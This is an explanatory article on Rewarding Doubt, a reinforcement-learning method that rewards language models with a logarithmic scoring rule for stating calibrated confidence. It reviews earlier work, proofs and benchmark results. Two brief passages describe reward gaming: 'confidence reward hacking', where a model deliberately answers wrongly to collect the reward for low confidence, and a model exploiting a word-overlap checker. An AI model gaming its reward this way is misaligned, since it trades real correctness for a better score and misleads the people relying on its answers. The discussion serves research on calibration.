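# Rewarding Doubt: reinforcement learning with scoring-rule rewards for calibrated confidence in language models

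## How models were taught to state their confidence before March 2025

Rewarding Doubt is a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a large language model to state, with each answer, the probability that the answer is correct. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich posted the first version of the paper, *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), in March 2025, and a revised version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score in Rewarding Doubt comes from the old statistical problem of how to grade a weather forecaster who says "70% chance of rain".

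Language models make false statements as fluently as true ones. A confidence score with each answer can help readers decide which answers to check, provided the score is informative about whether the answer is correct.

### What makes a stated confidence good

Researchers use the term verbalized confidence for a confidence level that a model writes as text in its output. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence are right. In symbols, P(correct | stated confidence = x) = x for every x. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, since any single answer is either right or wrong.

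The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The best possible expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Papers use different numbers of bins and different bin boundaries, so their ECE figures are only roughly comparable.

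A second metric, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of calibration. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A model can be perfectly calibrated by ECE and still have an AUROC no better than chance. Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right and states 60% confidence every time. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence matches accuracy, so the ECE is 0. But every pair of answers is tied in confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5, and the stated confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check.

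A proper scoring rule covers both failings in one number. A scoring rule takes a stated probability and an outcome and returns a score. It is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Two such rules matter here. Write c for the stated confidence:

Logarithmic score = log(c) if the answer is right, log(1 − c) if it is wrong (higher is better)

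Brier score = (c − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong (lower is better)

Many reasonable-looking scoring rules are not proper. One is the absolute gap |c − y|. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected gap is 0.48 at a stated confidence of 60% but only 0.40 at 100%, so a model trained to minimize the gap would learn to exaggerate its confidence. Under the Brier score, stating 100% instead of 60% raises the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.40.

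Unlike the Brier rule, the logarithmic rule sets no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. A wrong answer at 99% confidence has a Brier score of 0.98, and the worst possible score is 1. Its logarithmic score (with natural logarithms) is −4.6, which falls to −6.9 at 99.9% confidence.

Two models can both be right 60% of the time but differ in the confidence they report. One reports 60% for every answer. The other reports 90% for half of its answers and 30% for the rest, and those are the actual probabilities that the answers are right.

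| | Always says 60% | Says 90% or 30% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Average Brier score | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Average logarithmic score | −0.67 | −0.47 |

### Asking for a number

The easiest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of one), its token probabilities are often well calibrated. Chatbots then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people compare responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot trains to score well with it. RLHF tends to make the token probabilities less well calibrated, and companies often did not expose them, so in 2023 there was a particular reason to ask for confidence instead.

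Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared the confidence models stated as a number with the models' own probabilities, estimated by sampling ten answers per question. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and a Llama 2 chat model on trivia, school science and questions that invite common misconceptions. The stated numbers were usually better calibrated, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE). Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, helped further. On the science questions, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.256 for its sampled probabilities, 0.234 for a single stated number and 0.065 with four guesses. GPT-4's single stated number was still poorly calibrated on the misconception questions, with an ECE of 0.350.

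Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tested a wider range of tasks, including arithmetic and law, and reached more pessimistic conclusions. Their models mostly gave confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, whether or not the answers were right. Xiong and colleagues suspected that the models were imitating the way people talk about confidence. Averaged over eight datasets, ECE fell from 0.520 for GPT-3 to 0.180 for GPT-4. AUROC rose only from 0.513 to 0.627, so even the confidence stated by GPT-4, the best of the group, separated right answers from wrong ones not much better than chance.

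They also encountered the constant-confidence problem in practice. On grade-school mathematics, with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 93.6% of the answers right and gave 100% confidence to every one. Its stated confidence therefore could not separate right answers from wrong ones, yet its ECE was 0.064, which looks excellent. Better prompts often worked by raising accuracy towards an unchanged level of confidence.

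Asking a model the same question several times and measuring how often its answers agreed did help rank correct answers above incorrect ones. With five sampled answers per question, GPT-3.5's AUROC on the same mathematics set rose from 0.548 to 0.927. The gains were much smaller on other tasks, and five samples required five times as much compute as one.

### Reading confidence from inside the model

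A model may have information about whether its answer is right even when the confidence it writes is inaccurate. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic had already found evidence for this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using models of up to 52 billion parameters. In their first approach, the model proposed an answer, then was shown that answer and asked whether it was true or false. The probability the model assigned to "true", which they called P(True), separated right answers from wrong ones, and did so better in larger models. P(True) was poorly calibrated unless the prompt included worked examples.

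In their second approach, the model predicted P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, without seeing a proposed answer. They added a small output to the model for this prediction and trained it along with the rest of the network. To build the training data, they sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know".

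After training on trivia alone, P(IK) was well calibrated on new trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.864. On a task of predicting the last word of a passage, the AUROC fell to 0.606 and the Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%. Adding that task and two others to the training data largely fixed the problem. Kadavath and colleagues had also tried having the model write its confidence in words, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, but they dropped the approach after early experiments showed no major gain.

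Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, left the language model unchanged and trained a separate network, called a probe, on the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). The probe was small, with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, and it classified statements as true or false from the activations of one of the model's layers. They wrote a dataset of 6,084 statements on six topics, then trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't score well just by learning facts about one topic, such as which cities are in which countries. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. One of those models, OPT-6.7b, did barely better than chance when it was given a few labelled examples and asked directly.

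That is decent evidence that activations carry information about truth that prompting doesn't bring out. It is less clear how general this information is. *Not One Belief* (2026) reviews later findings that such truth signals carry over poorly between datasets, and that a probe may learn its training task rather than reveal what the model represents. It cites a study by Miao and Ungar, which found that the direction in activation space that predicts accuracy is nearly at right angles to the direction behind the model's stated confidence. If this holds widely, it would explain why a model can have useful internal signals and still write "95%" after every answer.

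A trained probe also does not change the text the model writes, so readers benefit from it only if a developer runs it alongside the model and displays the result.

### Supervised training, and the missing target

A model can also be trained to state its confidence more accurately. Lin, Hilton and Evans did this in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), before any of the prompting studies, and reported the first model to express calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language. They were interested in honesty, meaning that a model can communicate what it represents internally. They noted that a calibrated model isn't necessarily honest in this sense, since it could be calibrated by copying someone else who is.

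They chose arithmetic partly to rule out such copying, because GPT-3's strengths and weaknesses in arithmetic are so different from a person's. They divided the problems into narrow types by operation and number of digits, measured GPT-3's accuracy on each type, and used that accuracy as the target confidence for every question of that type. The training set contained about 10,000 addition and subtraction examples.

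The results were mixed. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208, the trained model's Brier score was 0.220, against 0.341 for a constant guess chosen using the training data. But the model was underconfident. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training questions and 65% on these, and the model's stated confidence didn't rise enough to match. On multiplication and division, its Brier score was about the same as the constant guess's (0.155 against 0.153), and its calibration error was more than twice as large. Lin and colleagues pointed out that difficulty shifts little between the training set and that test, which helps a constant guess.

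Other researchers taught models to decline to answer. The main version of *R-Tuning* (2023) trains the model on the dataset's correct answer to every question, with an added expression of certainty or uncertainty. A variant, R-Tuning-R, trains the model to respond to questions it is unsure of with statements such as "I do not know the answer". On datasets of unanswerable questions, the variant refused at a very high rate, while ordinarily fine-tuned models rarely did. *Alignment for Honesty* (2024), by Yang and colleagues, also trained models to refuse, but Bani-Harouni and colleagues list it among the methods that judge uncertainty by how well repeated samples agree.

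A refusal gives the reader much less information than a graded number. It shows only that the model's confidence fell below a single threshold, which the developer set in advance. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one point, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer loses nine points, that chance must be above 90%. Someone playing a pub quiz and someone checking a drug dose want different thresholds, and a number lets each of them choose. A refusal also leaves out the model's best guess, which may still be useful at 40% confidence.

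But graded confidence scores are difficult to teach through supervised training, because a dataset can show whether an answer was correct but not that it had, say, a 60% chance of being correct.

Training on the outcomes works for a separate output that produces a probability, and Kadavath and colleagues trained one this way with their 20 and 10 copies. It fails for a number written as text, because supervised training teaches a model to reproduce its training text in the proportions in which it occurs. If that text has "100%" after every right answer and "0%" after every wrong one, then on the kind of question it gets right 60% of the time, the model will learn to write "100%" six times in ten and "0%" the other four. To teach it to write "60%", someone has to estimate that figure first and put it in the training text.

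Every way of estimating a target confidence has its own errors. Lin and colleagues averaged over each type of problem, and they note that this gives "10 × 10 = 100" a low target because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong. Sampling is noisy. With 30 samples and a true rate of 60%, the estimate has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Sampling can also measure the wrong thing. Kadavath and colleagues give an example, which they credit to Owain Evans, of a model that must name a composite number between 1 and 100. By picking at random, it would be right about 75% of the time even if it couldn't tell a composite number from a prime. Targets can also come from token probabilities or from a probe. Bani-Harouni and colleagues argue that in all these cases the stated confidence can be no better than the estimates behind it. They add that even if a probe is trained towards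 perfect calibration, that guarantee does not carry over to a second model that learns to imitate the probe's output.

### Reinforcement learning before Rewarding Doubt

Reinforcement learning can train a model without a target confidence for each answer. It needs only a score for what the model wrote, which can be computed with a proper scoring rule from the stated confidence and whether the answer was correct. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that this would be more principled than their own supervised training, which they chose because it was easier to implement with OpenAI's API.

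Only some of the researchers who used reinforcement learning in 2024 based their rewards on a scoring rule. Leng and colleagues, in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), started from the RLHF used to make chatbots. According to Bani-Harouni and colleagues' summary, the paper's main finding was that standard reward models give higher scores to responses that express high confidence. A chatbot trained with such a reward model is therefore rewarded for sounding sure. Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections, PPO-M and PPO-C, named after proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Both aim to give high rewards to responses whose expressed confidence matches their correctness. Tao and colleagues (2024) rewarded agreement between stated confidence and human preference ratings, which measure how much people like a response, not whether it is true.

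LACIE (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trains a speaker model to answer questions while a second model, acting as a listener, judges from the wording how confident the speaker is. It uses preference training on pairs of better and worse outputs, favoring those where the confidence the listener perceives matches the correctness of the answer. It does not use a numerical score for calibration. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that LACIE led the model to abstain more when unsure. Using a listener lets the method apply to tone and phrasing as well as numbers, but the result depends on how one simulated listener interprets them.

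SaySelf, by Xu and colleagues (2024), came closer to what Lin and colleagues had suggested. According to Tan and colleagues, it first uses supervised training on empirical correctness rates, then reinforcement learning with a reward based on the Brier score. The estimated rates give the model a starting point, which the second stage can correct against actual outcomes. Tan and colleagues count SaySelf among the methods that treat answer accuracy as secondary to calibration.

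Band, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the logarithmic score to this work in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They trained models to write calibrated paragraphs, which is harder than giving calibrated short answers because a paragraph makes many claims and has no single probability of being correct. A reader uses only the information in the paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer. If the paragraph confidently states a falsehood, the reader gives the true answer little probability and the reward is very low. A paragraph that spreads its confidence over two plausible answers gets a higher reward.

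Band and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in two stages. The first taught it to express confidence. They sampled many paragraphs for each prompt, had another language model merge them into one summary with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared, and fine-tuned Llama 2 on the summaries. The second stage was reinforcement learning with PPO. Human readers would have been far too slow, so two trained models replaced them. One extracted candidate answers from the paragraph, and the other assigned probabilities to them.

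The resulting model gave readers much better-calibrated forecasts than a version trained by reinforcement learning for factual accuracy alone, and was at least as accurate. On trivia, this held for both human and simulated readers. With simulated readers, it extended to science and biomedical questions and, when checked claim by claim, to short biographies, a task the model wasn't trained on. Band and colleagues also checked for the constant-confidence problem, plotting accuracy against confidence to confirm that the model used a wide range of values and hadn't settled on its average accuracy. They didn't use the logarithmic score for evaluation because readers sometimes gave the true answer a probability of zero, and one such case makes the average loss infinite.

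Bani-Harouni and colleagues say they are the first to optimize the logarithmic score by reinforcement learning. That claim is too broad, because Band and colleagues had already done so with Llama 2, though they scored the forecast a reader made from the model's text. SaySelf trained first on estimated confidence targets and then used a different rule for reinforcement learning. Bani-Harouni and colleagues cite neither work. None of these earlier methods applied the logarithmic score directly to the number a model writes about its own answer.

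## The method: a logarithmic reward for the stated number

Rewarding Doubt trains a model on questions with known answers. The model answers each question and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. The reward depends on the rating and on whether the answer was right. Bani-Harouni and colleagues compare this to betting. A high rating is a large bet, and the model has to learn when it is worth the risk.

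### One training step

The prompt asks for an answer and an integer, where 0 means the model is certain that the answer is wrong and 10 that it is certain the answer is right. Training splits this into stages:

1. The model reads a question and writes an answer.
2. The training program fixes that answer and feeds it back to the model with the question.
3. The model writes its confidence.
4. A checker compares the answer with the dataset's accepted answers and marks it right or wrong.
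5. The program computes a reward from the mark and the confidence, and PPO (the algorithm that Band and colleagues also used) updates the model.

PPO compares each reward with a predicted reward. It makes the tokens that led to the reward more likely when the reward is higher than predicted and less likely when it is lower, and it limits how much one update can change the model. Rewarding Doubt applies PPO only to the confidence tokens. If the model gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 9, PPO makes "9" less likely after that question and answer, but it doesn't train the model to give a different answer.

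Bani-Harouni and colleagues separated the answer from the stated confidence so that calibration training would not affect accuracy. The separation also blocks what Tan and colleagues call confidence reward hacking, in which a model deliberately answers wrongly because a wrong answer with low confidence earns a high reward. The same weights still produce both the answer and the confidence, so an update to one can shift the other as a side effect, but the reward doesn't favor any particular shift in the answers.

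For trivia questions, the checker computes an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's words that appear in the accepted answer with the share of the accepted answer's words that appear in the model's. An answer that scores above 0.5 counts as correct. If the accepted answer is "John Quincy Adams" and the model writes "John Adams", the score is 0.8, so the checker marks the answer correct even though it names a different president. The model is therefore learning to predict whether the checker will mark its answer correct, which usually but not always matches whether the answer is true.

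### Why honesty pays best

Write c for the stated confidence, which is the rating divided by ten. The reward is the logarithmic score:

R = log(c) if the answer is right, log(1 − c) if it is wrong

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward for stating c is

f(c) = p log(c) + (1 − p) log(1 − c)

and its derivative is

f′(c) = p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c)

The first term is the model's average gain from raising its confidence slightly, and the second is its average loss. They are equal only when c = p. The second derivative, −p/c² − (1 − p)/(1 − c)², is negative everywhere between 0 and 1, so the curve has a single peak, at the true probability. This is the standard proof that the logarithmic rule is proper, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues present it as such.

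A simpler, linear reward would not train the model to state calibrated confidence. Suppose the model gained c points for a right answer and lost c points for a wrong one, where c is its stated confidence. If its answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is pc − (1 − p)c = (2p − 1)c. This is linear in c, so the model does best by stating the highest possible confidence when p is above 50% and zero when p is below 50%.

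The table compares the two rewards for an answer with a 70% chance of being right. For the logarithmic reward, it uses natural logarithms and treats full confidence as 0.999, for reasons explained below.

| Stated confidence | Log reward if right | Log reward if wrong | Average log reward | Average linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 | 0.28 |
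| 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 | 0.36 |
| 1 | −0.001 | −6.91 | −2.07 | 0.40 |

Under the linear reward, the model's expected reward rises the more it exaggerates its confidence, whereas the logarithmic reward is highest for the honest report of 0.7. Reporting 0.5 instead lowers the expected logarithmic reward by 0.08, while claiming certainty lowers it by 1.46, about 18 times as much.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues define the true probability as the likelihood that an answer is correct given the model's internal knowledge. A fixed answer is either right or wrong, but a 70% probability can be read as a frequency, meaning that 70% of the answers that look the same to the model, with the information it can use, are right.

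### Clipping, and a scale with eleven points

A wrong answer rated 10 would earn log(0), which is undefined. Bani-Harouni and colleagues therefore clip the confidence, so that 0 counts as 0.001 and 10 counts as 0.999. A wrong answer at full confidence then earns log(0.001), or −6.91.

The main text of the final paper correctly describes how to avoid log(0), but the formula in its appendix doesn't avoid it. For wrong answers, the appendix gives log(min(1 − c, 1 − ε)), with ε = 0.001. At full confidence, 1 − c is zero, so the formula returns log(0). Replacing it with log(max(1 − c, ε)) fixes the problem. The error is probably only a misprint, since the paper also rescales the rewards to run from −1 to 1, which is impossible if one of them is minus infinity. But anyone who reimplements the method from the appendix will run into it.

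The choice of ε has a larger effect with eleven confidence ratings than on a continuous scale, because it sets the penalty for a wrong answer rated 10. Bani-Harouni and colleagues argue that clipping hardly matters when ε is small, because it only stops the reward from distinguishing between confidences within ε of 0 or 1. Their argument holds on a continuous scale.

Since the expected reward has a single peak, the best available rating is always one of the two on either side of the true probability. Tan and colleagues prove a similar result for reward schemes that don't encourage deliberate wrong answers, a class that excludes the plain logarithmic rule. The best rating isn't always the nearest one, though. Setting the expected rewards of two neighboring ratings equal gives the probability at which the model should switch between them:

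- from 7 to 8 at 75.2%
- from 8 to 9 at 85.5%
- from 9 to 10 at 97.8%

A model with a 95% chance of being right should therefore state a confidence of 9, even though 95% is equally close to 9 and 10, and it should still state 9 at 97%. Symmetrically, it should state 0 only when its chance of being right is below 2.2%. With ε = 0.01, the switch from 9 to 10 would come at 96.0%.

The paper's claim that the best policy is "perfectly calibrated" is thus only approximately true of the model that Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained. If most of the answers rated 9 had a 95% chance of being right, the best policy would look underconfident on them, and its expected calibration error would be above zero.

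Rescaling the rewards to run from −1 to 1 doesn't change any of these switching points if the rescaling is linear. After linear rescaling, a wrong answer rated 9 earns about 0.33 and a wrong answer rated 10 earns −1, a drop of two-thirds of the whole range. The only other negative reward is for a right answer rated 0.

### From the best policy to a trained model

The proof shows which number is best to report for each answer, but not that training will find it. The model is never given p, only a right or wrong mark for each answer, so it has to learn from many different questions which of its answers tend to be right. Its activations may not contain that information, or training may not teach the model to use it.

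Training can also stall with the model giving every answer the same confidence, which looks good by some measures. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model used in most of the experiments, gets about 63% of the trivia questions right. Its average reward before rescaling would be −2.56 if it rated every answer 10, and −0.66 if it rated every answer 6. The model can therefore get most of the possible improvement by lowering its confidence on every answer, without learning which answers are more likely to be right.

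Bani-Harouni and colleagues report that training occasionally produced a model that gave every answer the same confidence, which they attribute to instability. Such a model could still have a low expected calibration error. They suggest adjusting the reward or adding constraints to keep the confidence levels varied.

### The training set-up

The experiments were small by the standards of language-model training. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-parameter chat model, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Each run took seven days on one Nvidia A40 GPU.

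For single answers, Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained the model on two passes through TriviaQA, a dataset of trivia questions, with a learning rate of 0.00001. They left out the evidence documents that the dataset supplies for each answer, so the model had to answer from memory. A response in the wrong format earned −3, well below the worst ordinary reward, so the model could not gain by omitting its confidence. The researchers kept the prompt neutral because they had noticed that giving the model a role such as "expert" changed its stated confidence.

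A second set-up used QAMPARI, a dataset of questions that each have several correct answers. The model lists every answer it can and gives each one a separate confidence rating. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained it for 24,000 steps with a batch size of eight and multiplied the reward by five to spread out its values. This scaling does not change which rating maximizes the expected reward.

### Title and authors of the two versions

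Stangel et al. (2025) and Bani-Harouni et al. (2026) are versions of the same work. The March 2025 version has "Confidence Calibration" in its subtitle and Paul Stangel as first author. The ICLR version uses "Calibrated Confidence Expression" instead and lists Stangel third, after David Bani-Harouni and Chantal Pellegrini, who are marked as equal contributors.

### How new the method was

Band and colleagues optimized the logarithmic rule by reinforcement learning before Bani-Harouni and colleagues, who overlooked this work when they claimed to be the first. Both groups used the same algorithm and took training questions from TriviaQA. But Band and colleagues scored a reader's forecast, so a "70%" in the model's paragraph affected the reward only through the reader's interpretation of it. They also had to add a penalty to make the reader's probabilities sum to one, because the rule would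 not have been proper without it. Rewarding Doubt needs no reader, and its proof applies directly to the number that a user sees.

The other close precedent did score the model's own number. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SaySelf*, trained a model with PPO on this reward:

R = 1 − 2 × (y − c)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in the Brier score. The formula reverses the sign of that score and rescales it to run from −1 to 1, so the formula is also proper. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% confidence gives an average reward of 0.58, while reporting 100% gives 0.40.

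Xu and colleagues estimated the confidence targets for their supervised stage by sampling 100 responses to each question. They added a reinforcement learning stage because supervised training tended to produce similar confidence for right and wrong answers. In that stage, the model generated its answer, its confidence and an explanation of its uncertainty together, and the reward applied to the whole response.

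Bani-Harouni and colleagues combined elements of both precedents by applying the logarithmic rule to the confidence number the model stated. They also held the answer fixed and skipped the supervised stage, so they did not need to estimate confidence targets.

It is hard to tell how much the choice of rule contributed, because the baselines that Bani-Harouni and colleagues list don't include a model trained in the same way with the Brier score. The Brier score punishes false certainty much less severely. When the true probability is 70%, claiming certainty instead of stating 70% lowers the expected reward a little over twice as much as stating 50% does, compared with 18 times as much under the clipped logarithmic rule. The logarithmic rule's severity could make it better at curing overconfidence, or it could make training less stable, since a few confident mistakes produce very large penalties.

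## What the experiments found, and how far the gains carried over

On trivia, training came close to finding the best confidence score for each answer, which the proof had not guaranteed. It cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA from 0.3459 to 0.0226, while accuracy stayed at about 63%. AUROC rose from 0.5858 to 0.8592.

The AUROC is the more impressive figure, since stating 63% for every answer would also have brought the ECE close to zero. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also plotted the ratings, most of which were 8 or above before training. After training, the ratings covered a wide range, including low values.

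Not every run ended this well. An earlier version of the paper reports the collapse to one fixed confidence mentioned above, but the ICLR version leaves it out. The researchers didn't say how many runs collapsed, so someone planning a week-long training run can't tell how likely it is to fail. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) suggest a mechanism in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They prove, for a simplified model of such training, that the push towards or away from a confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it. A model that has settled on one number therefore gets very little push to try others.

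### Other methods on the same trivia

The table gives most of the TriviaQA results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Verbalize is the untrained model, asked with the same prompt as Rewarding Doubt.

| Method | Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalize | Number the untrained model writes | 0.3459 | 0.5858 | about 0.63 |
| Surrogate token | Probability of "true" when the model judges its own answer | 0.3686 | 0.5923 | 0.5933 |
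| Top-K | Number written beside each of five guesses | 0.1611 | 0.6673 | 0.6023 |
| Sequence probability | Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.3156 | 0.7804 | 0.5955 |
| Self-consistency | Similarity of ten sampled responses | 0.1134 | 0.8213 | 0.6224 |
| LACIE | A second model's reading of the wording | 0.12 | 0.72 | not given |
| Trained probe | Small network reading the activations | 0.0189 | 0.8173 | 0.5925 |
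| Rewarding Doubt | Number the trained model writes | 0.0226 | 0.8592 | 0.6309 |

Some methods separate correct from incorrect answers well without any training. Self-consistency's AUROC, for example, is only 0.04 below Rewarding Doubt's. But it needs far more compute, because the model reasons through every question ten times, while Rewarding Doubt adds a few tokens to one answer.

The untrained methods could also have achieved better ECE with a correction to their scores. Sequence probability ranks answers fairly well, but its scores don't match how often the answers are right. A developer could measure the accuracy of answers at each score on the training questions, then report that accuracy instead of the score. If accuracy rises steadily with the score, this correction preserves the ranking and therefore the AUROC. The baselines don't include this step, although it needs only the right-or-wrong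 marks that Rewarding Doubt also trains on.

Another baseline, in which the model reasons step by step before answering, may have had a faulty prompt. The prompt printed in the final paper uses a confidence scale from 0 to 10, but it describes values closer to 5 as meaning a lower chance of being wrong. That description fit the March 2025 version, where this baseline used a scale from 0 to 5. If the researchers ran the prompt as printed, the model received contradictory instructions.

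Bani-Harouni and colleagues copied the LACIE figures from that method's own paper, which measures calibration differently. In *LACIE* (2024), confidence is the probability that a second model, Mistral-7B, would accept the answer after reading how the first model phrased it. The ECE there excludes questions on which the model abstained and weights nine confidence bins equally, regardless of how many answers each contains. The gap between 0.12 and 0.0226 is therefore poor evidence about which method calibrates better.

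The trained probe is the strongest competitor. Its ECE is slightly lower than Rewarding Doubt's (by 0.004) and its AUROC is clearly lower, but the two methods scored different answers. The probe's prompt asked only for an answer, while Rewarding Doubt's also asked for a confidence, and the probe's answers were correct less often (59% against 63%). Both metrics depend on the mix of easy and hard answers, so the small difference in ECE is weak evidence that the probe is better calibrated. A cleaner test would have run the probe on the answers that Rewarding Doubt scored.

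Bani-Harouni and colleagues take the results as support for Azaria and Mitchell's finding that a model's activations carry information about truth, and argue that their training teaches the model to express that information. This is plausible, since a probe reading a single layer did so well. But the training also changes about 42 million parameters, so the model could have learned to compute something new.

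Rewarding Doubt repeats the trivia experiment on four more models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The probe had a lower ECE than the Rewarding Doubt model on all four, though it again used its own prompt and its answers were often less accurate. On Gemma-2-9B it also had a slightly higher AUROC, although the paper's table bolds Rewarding Doubt's figure as the best. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell slightly after training, from 0.6662 to 0.6497, which is possible because answers and confidence share the same weights. All the models have between 3 billion and 9 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show whether larger models would gain as much.

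The word-overlap checker is another reason for caution, because it can mark correct answers wrong. If the accepted answer is "Paris" and the model writes "the capital is Paris", the extra words lower the F1 score to 0.5 or less, and the answer is marked wrong. A model could therefore earn reward by giving low confidence to wordy answers. The same checker marks the test questions, so this habit would raise the AUROC on TriviaQA without making the confidence a better guide to truth. The results don't show how large this effect is.

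### Questions with several answers

QAMPARI is much harder for the same model. Only about a quarter of the answers the model lists are right, and before training it was badly overconfident about them. The final version of the paper gives two different results for the model trained on this task.

| Method on QAMPARI | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalize | 0.2549 | 0.5319 | 0.6047 |
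| Sequence probability | 0.1927 | 0.5324 | 0.5942 |
| Trained probe | 0.2233 | 0.1117 | 0.6481 |
| Rewarding Doubt, final main table | 0.2480 | 0.0816 | 0.6947 |
| Rewarding Doubt, first version and a later table in the final one | not given | 0.1061 | 0.7268 |

Both results are far better than the untrained model's, but the size of Rewarding Doubt's lead over the probe depends on which pair of figures is used. With the first pair, it leads by 0.030 on ECE and 0.047 on AUROC. With the second, the ECE lead shrinks to 0.006 and the AUROC lead grows to 0.079.

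Bani-Harouni and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The first version of the paper describes 32,000 training steps for QAMPARI and the final version 24,000, so they may have retrained the model and updated only one of the tables, but this is a guess. A citation of a QAMPARI result is clearer if it names the table the result comes from.

### From trivia to unfamiliar questions

A confidence score is most useful on questions unlike those in the training set. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested the trivia-trained model, without further training, on two multiple-choice datasets, MedQA (medical exam questions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). They also tested the single-answer model on QAMPARI, whose questions have lists of answers.

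An overconfident model can reduce its ECE on a new dataset just by lowering all its confidence scores. Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the AUROC, so a rise in AUROC is better evidence that the model has learned to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues also tested Rewarding Doubt on the newer model Qwen3-8B. When they trained that model with a reward based on the Brier score, only the ECE improved. The model had shifted between a few confidence scores that it used often.

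The table below includes the ECE of a hypothetical model that states 63% confidence, its accuracy on trivia, after every answer. Its AUROC would be 0.5 on every dataset. This comparison helps separate the effect of lower confidence from that of better distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

| Test | ECE before | ECE after | ECE of a constant 63% | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
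| MedQA | 0.4480 | 0.1145 | 0.11 | 0.5075 | 0.6649 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.2820 | 0.2930 | 0.09 | 0.5425 | 0.6385 |
| QAMPARI, several answers | 0.5319 | 0.1777 | 0.38 | 0.6047 | 0.6617 |

On MedQA, the AUROC is better evidence of transfer than the ECE. The untrained model's confidence was barely better than chance at separating right medical answers from wrong ones, and training on trivia questions made it modestly informative. The ECE fell by three-quarters, but the model gets about 52% of these questions right, so stating 63% confidence every time would have produced an equally low ECE.

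On CommonsenseQA the ECE did not improve. It rose slightly, from 0.2820 to 0.2930, but the paper's 95% interval for the untrained model is much wider than for the other rows, so the rise isn't good evidence that calibration got worse. The kind of error has probably changed, though. The trained model got 71.6% of the questions right, and since confidence can't exceed 100%, overconfidence can add at most the share of wrong answers, 0.284, to the ECE. The reported ECE is higher than that, so the trained model must be underconfident on some answers.

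The trained model may be underconfident on most of the multiple-choice questions. If so, its average confidence would be about 42% on questions it gets right 72% of the time. The change of format may be the cause. A blind guess at an open trivia question is almost never right, but a blind guess among a few options often is, and training only on open questions wouldn't teach the model to allow for that. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-3 was also underconfident when they tested it on questions easier than those in its training set.

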